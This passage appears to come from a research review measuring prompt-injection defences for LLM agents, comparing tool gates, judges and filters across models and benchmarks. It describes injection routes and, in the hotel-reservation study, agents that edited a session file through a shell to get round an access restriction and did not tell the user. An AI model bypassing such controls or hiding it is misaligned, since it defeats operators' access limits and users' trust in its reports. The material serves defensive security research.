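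Four of the ten defences restrict tool calls or their arguments. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL, appeared in the AgentDyn tests described earlier. The fourth, ROPE, traces the source of each sensitive argument and blocks the call if the value comes from untrusted content instead of the user. The table gives attack success rates against these four defences, first with the fixed attack and then with the generated ones.

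| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% → 52.4% | 8.2% → 7.7% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% → 8.7% | 1.8% → 1.5% | 0.3% → 1.0% | 1.8% → 1.8% | 0.5% → 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% → 34.7% | 1.5% → 3.6% | 3.9% → 9.0% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 3.3% → 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.6% → 16.5% | 2.8% → 4.6% | 1.3% → 2.8% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 1.5% → 1.5% |
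| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% → 1.8% | 0% → 0.5% | 0.3% → 1.5% | 0.3% → 0.5% | 0% → 0.3% |

Some rates fall with the generated attacks because *AutoDojo* requires each one to differ from the attacks it started with. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each cell is the safer guide.

Without a defence, the fixed attack's success rate ranged from 0.3% to 58.6% depending on the model. With any of these four restrictions, neither attack's success rate exceeded 9.0% for any model. CaMeL's rates hardly differed between the two attacks. Its few failures were all in Travel, possibly because one of the attacker's goals there is a hotel recommendation, which needs no tool call.

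The attack success rate against DRIFT at least doubled on all five models with the generated attacks, though it stayed low. DRIFT uses a language model during the run to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so injected text can influence part of the defence. Both DRIFT and Progent used GPT-4o as the supporting model, whichever model ran the agent. The search for attacks used a cheaper supporting model, so attacks tuned against GPT-4o might have succeeded more often.

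The cost in legitimate work varied much more between models than the attack success rates did:

| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 49.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 66.7% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 59.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 45.6% | 40.4% |

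With DRIFT, Gemini completed two more of the 57 tasks than it did undefended, while DeepSeek completed 17 fewer. With CaMeL, GPT-5.4-mini completed 14 fewer and DeepSeek 29 fewer. An operator can't assume that benign utility measured with one model will hold for another, even if the restriction is identical.

Vague requests could also weaken a restriction on one model and not on others. *AutoDojo* separates tasks in which the user names no action, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. On the three models in its main analysis, at most 11% of attacks on such tasks got past Progent, DRIFT or ROPE. But with DeepSeek as the agent, generated attacks got past Progent in 5 of 24 cases (21%), compared with one for the fixed attack. The 24 cases come from only four tasks, too few to give a precise rate, but these requests give a rule-writer the least information about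 what to allow.

The remaining six defences filter text or change the prompt. PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences, stopped every fixed attack on all five models, but generated attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 10.5% on DeepSeek, and between 0.8% and 5.1% on the other three. A zero success rate across models from four developers therefore doesn't show that a defence works regardless of the model or the attack. The reason to expect a fixed rule to keep that rate at zero is its design, which doesn't let any model break the rule.

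The choice of model can also make a comparison of defences uninformative. On Claude Haiku 4.5, generated attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time, whether the model had one of the ten defences or none, so a study using only that model could not have distinguished effective defences from useless ones.

### Changing the agent and the judge separately

Some gates contain their own language model, so an operator can change the agent's model, the gate's model, or both. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested these changes separately.

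Kairos is a monitor that runs outside the agent's virtual machine. The operator lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code checks the origin of the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a web address. If they come from a trusted source and the data may go to that destination, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a judge (a language model in the tests) decides. The monitor can hold some doubtful actions while the agent carries on with a stand-in result, so that the judge sees what the agent does next.

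The main tests ran AgentDojo with three agent models and kept GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives results without and with Kairos.

| Agent model | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% → 1.3% | 87.0% → 84.6% | 72.0% → 76.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% → 2.4% | 29.8% → 32.3% | 24.6% → 34.0% |

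Attack success fell to a similar level for all three agents, and each agent's benign utility stayed roughly the same. Llama completed fewer than a third of the legitimate tasks with or without the monitor, so the monitor doesn't explain its low utility. Utility under attack rose for all three. After a refusal, the agent receives a notice that the rest of the user's request still stands, and Hempel and colleagues attribute some of the increase to this notice.

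To find out what the judge contributed, they removed it and refused every action it would have ruled on. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the attack success rate stayed within normal variation between runs, but benign utility fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. On these attacks, the fixed policy provided the security, and the judge allowed legitimate work that the policy alone would have blocked. In the runs without attacks, the judge wrongly refused only one action.

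Hempel and colleagues then tried three sizes of Qwen3.5 in each role, on Banking alone. They scored each pairing by multiplying benign utility by the share of attacks that failed.

| Judge | 9B agent | 27B agent | 35B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50.8 | 40.7 | 62.6 |
| 9B | 68.8 | 80.6 | 92.5 |
| 27B | 81.2 | 93.1 | 87.5 |
| 35B | 79.5 | 93.1 | 86.3 |

The smallest agent had the lowest score with every judge. The judge's effect is less clear. Replacing the 27B judge with the 9B one lowered the score by about 12 points with two of the agents but raised it by five with the third. Banking has 16 legitimate tasks and each pairing ran once, so one task is worth about six points, and a 12-point drop could mean two failed tasks. The combined score also doesn't show whether a weaker judge refused legitimate actions or let attacks through. The table only weakly supports the paper's advice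 that a mid-sized judge is good enough.

The attacks generated with AutoDojo give clearer evidence that a judge can fail. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the judge, 8.8% of them succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own. More persuasive attacks could succeed more often. The judge can't release an action that the operator's policy forbids outright, but the policies tested had no outright prohibitions, so the tests didn't measure how much those would help.

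### Developers' own figures

Developers also test their models against injection before release, and some publish the results in documents called system cards. A single model's results depend heavily on the test, so using these figures to compare models from several companies can be misleading.

VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card. In a restricted coding environment without safeguards, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

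Results from different companies also differ in what they measure and how hard the test was. VentureBeat sets a score of 0.963 from OpenAI beside a figure of 31.5% for Anthropic's browser agent, which ran on Opus 4.8 without safeguards. OpenAI's score measures resistance to known attacks in one setting. Anthropic's figure is the share of attempts that succeeded across 129 browser environments, against an attacker that adapted to the model's responses. Subtracting OpenAI's score from one gives an apparent failure rate of 3.7%, less than an eighth of Anthropic's, but Anthropic's test was harder, and we can't tell from these figures how either company's model would have done on the other's test.

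In August 2026 OpenAI published attack success rates for indirect injection against its GPT-5.6 models: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, these rates measure the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. Shaw's rate for Terra without a gate, one success in 43, is close to OpenAI's. But Shaw used different attacks and scoring, and probably ran too few trials to notice if the true rate were twice as high.

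Comparisons between one developer's models are safer if the test stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. That is reasonable evidence of progress. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but comparing this with the 31.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 would show an improvement in the model itself only if both tests ran without safeguards.

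Even one company's tests change over time. Anthropic's report that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6 is based partly on a new benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards block injections less well than before, and notes similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Yet Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan benchmark, scoring 2.6%, less than half the rate for Opus 4.8. Both findings can be true if a model improves on one test and gets worse on another.

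Results for other kinds of attack don't show how often prompt injection succeeds. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a jailbreak is an attempt, usually by the user, to make the model break its own safety rules. That comparison doesn't measure how often either model follows instructions hidden in an email.

Some developers publish no figures for prompt injection. VentureBeat found none in Google's or Meta's model cards, although Google claimed stronger resistance for Gemini 3 in its launch materials. For the earlier Gemini 2.5, Google credited both training on adversarial data and extra layers in its own product. A developer who calls the model from a different application benefits from the training but may not get all of those layers, and can't tell how much protection remains without separate figures for the training and the layers.

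## Where measurements depart from predictions

A test result can differ from a structural prediction for three reasons. The theorem behind the prediction may be wrong, the tested system may not meet one of the theorem's assumptions, or the test may measure something the prediction doesn't cover, as when a scorer counts an attack as successful even though the gate refused every call. The studies below show five kinds of departure, none of which is a counterexample to a theorem.

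| Departure | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The attack uses a permitted tool with the attacker's arguments | Unmet assumption: the gate removes every tool an injection could use |
| The agent gets round the gate | Unmet assumption: every route to the data passes through the gate |
| The attack arrives in the conversation with the user | Unmet assumption: attackers can't write to trusted channels |
| Real models obey attacks at different rates from simulated ones | Wrong assumption about the model, which the prediction for the gate doesn't use |
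| A predicted route turns out to be harmless | Different measure: the prediction concerns what could happen, and the test concerns what does |

### Permitted tool, attacker's argument

To find out how many AgentDojo attacks could get past a gate that checks only tool names, *ToolFence* compared the tool calls in the benchmark's reference solutions for each user task and each attacker goal.

| Environment | Attack needs another tool | Task's own tools are enough | No comparable tool call |
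|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 222 | 18 | 0 |
| Slack | 86 | 19 | 0 |
| Travel | 114 | 6 | 20 |
| Banking | 102 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 524 | 85 | 20 |

The last two columns make up 17% of the 629 pairs, which matches the share that AgentDojo's developers expected their tool filter to miss. The task's own tools are enough to carry out 29% of the attacks in Banking but only 8% of those in Workspace. Newer versions of the benchmark take most of their pairs from Workspace, so their overall averages probably make gates based on tool names look more effective.

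The gate in *ToolFence* also checks arguments. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and states where each sensitive argument must come from, such as the user's own words or a particular field in another tool's output. Ordinary code then checks every call against these permissions. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, the code allows that payment once and blocks a second one, as well as a payment of $100 to Mallory. When the agent needs to make a call the permissions don't cover, a separate model decides whether to add a permission for it.

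The table gives attack success rates with Qwen3-max as the agent. The AgentDojo figures are averages over six styles of attack.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | No defence | Tool filter | Gate with argument checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Retrieved content | 21.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Retrieved content and stored memory | 40.2% | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 10.1% | 6.1% |
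| AgentLAB | Several records, read over many steps | 76.3% | 40.4% | 29.4% |

The argument checks also interfere with legitimate work less than the tool filter does. On AgentDojo, benign utility was 66.3% with no defence, 64.3% with the full gate and 48.3% with the tool filter.

The filter's 1.5% on AgentDojo hides the weakness because attacks that need another tool outnumber those that don't by six to one. When *ToolFence* scored the two groups separately on four models, the filter stopped many of the attacks that needed another tool but was noticeably more vulnerable to the rest. The gap was widest for the strongest attacks. The clearest evidence comes from switching off only the gate's argument checks, which raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0% with Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench and left utility under attack almost unchanged.

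In another experiment, a check on the tool's name stopped only 31 of 285 unauthorised calls and let 89% through. That rate mostly reflects how the researchers built the collection of calls. They had added calls made at the wrong stage of a task and calls that repeated a permission already used up, neither of which a check on names can catch.

The full gate let five of the 285 calls through, all from one banking task in which the user's request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The check on the number's origin passed because the number came from the user. A rule about where a value came from cannot stop a payment to an account that the user named.

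AgentLAB remains the hardest benchmark for this gate, with 38.3% of attacks succeeding on Llama. Its attacks spread instructions over several records, so the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. *ToolFence* attributes some failures to the reviewing model, which can grant overly broad permissions. In others, the attacker adds false options to the records and the agent picks one.

These results are consistent with the structural prediction for a tool filter, which is only that tools off the list will not run. The fence theorem gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires the gate to revoke every tool an injection can call, and a tool filter leaves the task's own tools available. Argument checks stop some of the remaining attacks but not all. In the *NOMOS* banking test, payments were still diverted to known payees.

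### Routes outside the gate

A restriction on a tool can work perfectly while the agent reaches the same data in another way. *The Stochastic Deputy* tested this with agents that look up hotel reservations. The person using the agent has access to three hotels, but each session concerns only one of them. In the main trials, the user gives a plausible business reason for wanting the figures of a second hotel. The study compares three designs:

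- **Hotel as an argument.** The agent names a hotel, and the server checks that the user has access to it.
- **No hotel argument.** The server takes the hotel from the session, so the agent has no way to name another.
- **Written rule.** The tool is the same as in the first design, but the prompt forbids the agent to look up another hotel.

| Design | Trials | Agent tried to get the other hotel's data | Agent got it |
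|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel as an argument | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 12 |
| Written rule | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The first design let every attempt through because the user had access to both hotels. In the second, the reservations tool never accepted a call that named another hotel. The 12 agents that got the data used a shell, a tool for running commands on the computer, to change the session's record of which hotel they were working on, and then called the reservations tool normally. None of them told the user. The researchers' first method for finding these cases in the logs detected only five of the 12.

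Eleven of the 12 cases came from 13 trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other came from 13 trials with GPT-5.4 mini. No cases occurred in 13 trials with Claude Opus 5 or in 15 trials across three versions of GPT-5.6.

All 12 agents had a shell, so the researchers at first suspected that it explained the difference. To check, they ran Claude Opus 5 with the same tools and prompts in 15 trials with a shell and file access and 15 without. It got no data from the other hotel in any of them. They conclude that such access is necessary, because an agent that can't write to the record can't change it, but not sufficient.

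The comparison is weaker than it appears. Judging by the trial counts, only five of each 15 trials used the plausible business request. The other ten used injections that Claude ignored even when the tool accepted any of the user's hotels. For zero successes in five trials, the 95% Wilson interval extends to 43%. The study also didn't test Gemini without a shell, although Gemini got round the restriction most often.

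The models differed just as much in which injections led them to try to fetch the other hotel's data. The next table gives the share of trials in which each model fetched it under the first design, for two injections. One was in the user's message and imitated an official system instruction, and the other was in a guest's note that the tool returned.

| Model | Business request | Imitation of a system instruction | Guest's note |
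|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Claude ignored both injections but fetched the data every time it had a business reason. GPT-5.4 mini always followed one kind of injection and never the other, while the newer GPT-5.6 models followed neither. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

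*The Stochastic Deputy* also reports that the injections leaked nothing in 108 trials of the second and third designs, and takes this as evidence that the second design works. But all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which also resisted the same injections under the first design, so the results don't show whether the restriction prevents leaks.

The test did not meet the assumption of complete mediation, because the session's record was an ordinary file that the agent could edit. The deployed system keeps this information in a signed token, which the agent can't forge without a private key. The researchers sent the live server requests with seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credentials, and it refused them all. This supports the claim that signing closes this route, although a shell may open others, as Kodathala found when two agent runtimes kept their built-in tools.

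### Attacks through the conversation

Many tests of tool gates put the attacker's text in tool results, which the defence is designed to cover. But an agent that lacks a necessary detail will ask the user for it, and an outsider may be able to alter the reply if it passes through a shared workspace or another service.

In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) built 728 test cases from AgentDojo by removing one necessary detail from each user request, such as a date or a recipient. The agent has to ask for the detail, and a simulated user supplies it. The attacker's goal is the same in every version of a case, but it can appear in a tool result, in the user's messages, or in the reply returned through the tool for asking questions.

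The table gives attack success rates for two defences tested on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One is a tool filter like AgentDojo's, except that it always keeps the tool for asking questions. The other is a text filter that removes suspicious passages from tool results and user messages.

| Position of the attacker's text | No defence | Tool filter | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result, complete request | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
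| Tool result, after the agent has asked its question | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Reply returned by the question tool | 24.3% | 19.3% | 12.3% |
| User's first message | 74.7% | 54.7% | 30.4% |
| User's follow-up message | 79.4% | 59.9% | 29.3% |
| User's message answering the question | 82.8% | 56.0% | 34.3% |

With the tool filter, attacks through tool results almost never succeeded, while those through user messages succeeded more than half the time. Much of this difference comes from when the filter chooses the tools. It does so before the agent reads any tool results, but with the user message in view, so an attack in that message can make the tool it needs look relevant. The success rates don't show how often this happened. But only about a sixth of AgentDojo's original attacks can be carried out with just the tools the user's task requires, so most of the successes through user messages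 probably involved a tool that the filter kept because of the attacker's text.

The text filter did better than the tool filter against attacks in the conversation, since it could remove some of the attacker's instructions from a message. Both defences reduced benign utility on complete requests without an attack, from 95.6% to 71.3% with the tool filter and to 67.4% with the text filter.

Without a defence, putting the attack in the reply to the agent's question also made several other models much more vulnerable. The attack's success rate rose from 1.8% in a tool result to 34.0% in a reply on o3, and from 11.1% to 63.1% on Kimi K2.5. It stayed at about 2% on Claude Opus 4.7. The rates for replies include only the cases in which a model asked its question, which ranged from 54% to 81% of the total, but the pattern was the same in the 68 cases where all ten models asked.

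An attack's success depends much more on where the injected text arrives than on whether the agent is in the middle of a clarification. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking a question raised the success of attacks in tool results by 2.3 percentage points in matched cases. Moving the attack into the reply raised it by 22.9 points. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that an agent treats the reply as task information because the agent requested it.

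Results for user messages and for replies need different interpretations. An agent is supposed to do what its user's messages say, so a test that puts the attacker's goal there partly measures ordinary instruction-following. Sehwag and colleagues include these attacks as a stronger baseline. If an outsider can write to a channel that carries the user's words, the assumption of trusted channels does not hold for that deployment. In Dongol's analysis, a trusted input can restore tools that the monitor has revoked, so an attacker who controls such an input could undo the restriction.

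Checks on arguments could fail in the same way. The banking rule in *NOMOS* allows payments to anyone the user has named, so it would presumably accept an account number that an attacker had inserted into the user's reply. The two attacks that still worked after an email assistant was split into a reader and a sender probably succeeded for a similar reason, since the sender relied on the reader's summary.

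Sehwag and colleagues used one missing detail, one round of questions, and attacks not adapted to the defences. They expect longer and less structured conversations to give attackers more opportunities.

### Wrong assumptions about the model

Researchers sometimes simulate a model because simulation is cheap and lets them test an attacker who tries many times. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the probability that the model obeys an injection is

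$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_0+bs-\delta)}},$$

apart from a small adjustment for each task. Here $s$ is the strength of the attack, $a_0$ sets how readily the model obeys in general, $b$ sets how much strength matters, and $\delta$ is the effect of a defence such as a written warning. The researchers assumed $\delta = 1.5$ for a warning, which divides the odds of obedience by about 4.5. Under this law, a stronger attack always works more often.

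A later test used a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a summarisation task with a harmless injected tool call. It covered six attacks, already ranked by strength, and took 24 samples of each attack with and without a written warning.

| Attack level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed, no warning | 4.2% | 20.8% | 50.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Obeyed, with warning | 0.0% | 16.7% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

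The success rate peaks at level 2 and then falls sharply, which the assumed law can't produce (p ≈ 10⁻⁹). The levels are different kinds of attack, with no common scale of strength. The warning had no detectable effect. The model obeyed the injected instructions in 20 of 144 samples without it and 18 of 144 with it.

This is enough to reject the law for this model and task, but not to establish another in its place. At the two highest levels, only about half of the outputs could be read as tool calls, so the low rates there may mean that the model was confused rather than resistant. The researchers also didn't keep the original outputs and had to reconstruct the counts from printed percentages.

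Putting the measured rates into the simulation hardly changed the results for defences that check tool calls outside the model. The table gives the share of simulated attacks that succeeded within ten attempts.

| Defence | Assumed law | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning | 100% | 99.5% |
| Marked text and a detector | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| Hardened argument checks | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 7.7% | 7.7% |

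The simulation has 13 tasks, and permissions limited to the task leave the attacker a way through in only one of them, or 7.7%. Ten attempts are usually enough to find it, whichever rule is assumed for how the model obeys injected instructions. With only one attempt, the success rate against these permissions ranged from 0.5% to 7.7% as the researchers varied the model's assumed tendency to obey.

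Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the same tasks with real models as agents, using 156 attack trials for each defence and model. Separately, they counted how many of 33 working variants of the attacks each gate would let through if a model proposed them.

| Gate | Variants let through | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 33 | 66% | 86% |
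| List of permitted tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1 | 1% | 8% |

With permissions limited to the task, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of trials and the larger model in 84%. The attack succeeded in 2 trials with the smaller model and 12 with the larger. All 14 successes came from one task, in which the agent is allowed to write a status report and the attack makes it write a false one. Each task had 12 trials, so the attack apparently succeeded in every trial of this task with the larger model.

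The same attack got through with both models, but at rates that depended on the model. The gate's structure predicts which attacks can pass. The scoring guarantees part of this result, because the gate's permissions match the list the test uses to decide what counts as unauthorised.

The table also shows that a fixed attack can hide a difference between gates. The hardened argument checks let through a third as many variants as the simple ones, yet success rates in live trials were almost the same for both. The live attacks didn't vary the form of their arguments, so they didn't test how well the hardened checks block such variants.

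The researchers also assumed in their simulation that a text detector weakens as the attacker keeps trying, so that nearly every attack eventually succeeds. From the live results, however, they estimate that ten attempts against marked text and a detector would succeed 38% of the time on the smaller model and never on the larger one. These estimates come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector.

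The gate also helped the smaller model with legitimate work, which the simulation did not predict. Benign utility rose from 50% with no defence to 71% with permissions limited to the task. Without a gate, this model made unauthorised calls in 40% of trials with no attacker, and blocking those calls gave it a chance to recover. The larger model made no such mistakes, and its benign utility stayed at 99%.

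The failed assumption was about how a model responds to attacks. Estimates of how often attacks succeed relied on it, but the structural prediction for the gate did not, so that prediction still held.

### Predicted routes that prove harmless

Predictions can also be too cautious and include a route to harm that no attacker can use. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, looked for routes to harm in the source code of 43 agents from public GitHub repositories. Because a tool's description may leave out what the tool really does, their system reads the code, without running the agent. It maps the tools and the channels that connect them, such as files, shared memory and network requests, and then searches the map for dangerous paths. A language model interprets any code that fixed rules can't resolve, but it can't overrule what the rules have established.

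In one example, a news tool stores its password for a news service in memory that all the tools share. A second tool sends the contents of that memory to a server that holds the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless, but together they send the password to a server that doesn't need it.

The analysis assumes the worst case. The model decides at run time which tools to call and in what order, so the analysis allows for any order. Once one tool has put untrusted text in the model's context, the analysis treats every tool the model can call as exposed to that text, even if code cleans the data along the way.

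The search found about 1,900 distinct paths. Of these, 1,692 let outside text reach the model as an indirect injection. The most serious are 107 paths that let an attacker run code and 16 that expose passwords or keys. Santra and colleagues checked those 123 by hand and confirmed that each exists in the code. An automated verification agent checked the rest and accepted 99.4% of the candidates rated high in severity and 98.4% of those rated medium. These percentages measure agreement between two automated steps, so they don't establish that an attacker could use the paths.

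For stronger evidence, the researchers built working attacks for ten of the findings, in nine different agents, and ran them on local copies with invented data. Six of the ten let the attacker run arbitrary code. All ten worked when the agents used Qwen2.5 7B, nine of them on the first attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked crude attempts, but all ten worked against it once the researchers framed them more subtly. A tester who had tried only the crude versions might have wrongly concluded that some usable routes were harmless.

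At least two of the ten don't depend on the model. The agent loads a stored file when it starts, and if an attacker has tampered with that file, the attacker's code runs before the model makes any decision. A gate on the model's tool calls would not detect this, and making the model more resistant to injection would not prevent it.

The ten cases can't be used to estimate how many of the other paths are harmless, because the researchers chose the cases from the serious findings and didn't report trying to exploit a random sample. A path that nobody has exploited may be impossible to exploit, or a better attack may succeed.

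Two agents accounted for 85% of the candidates that the verification agent rejected. Santra and colleagues trace the rejections from those two to a few rules that classified the agents' data channels too broadly. The most common mistake was to treat any file that an agent read as a place where an attacker could plant instructions, including internal files that only the developers could write to.

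Such a path is a real vulnerability if the attacker can write files on the same machine, but an outsider who can only send messages and documents to the agent can't use it. The analysis correctly found that text in the file would reach the model, and its only mistake was about who could put text there.

For the remaining paths, a failed attack would not refute the prediction, which is only that a route exists, not how often a model will take it. The analysis can also miss a real leak, which is more dangerous and harder to notice. When an agent assembles a file's name while running, the analysis can't determine which file the agent will open. It then assumes that the file contains nothing secret, because assuming otherwise would produce too many false alarms.
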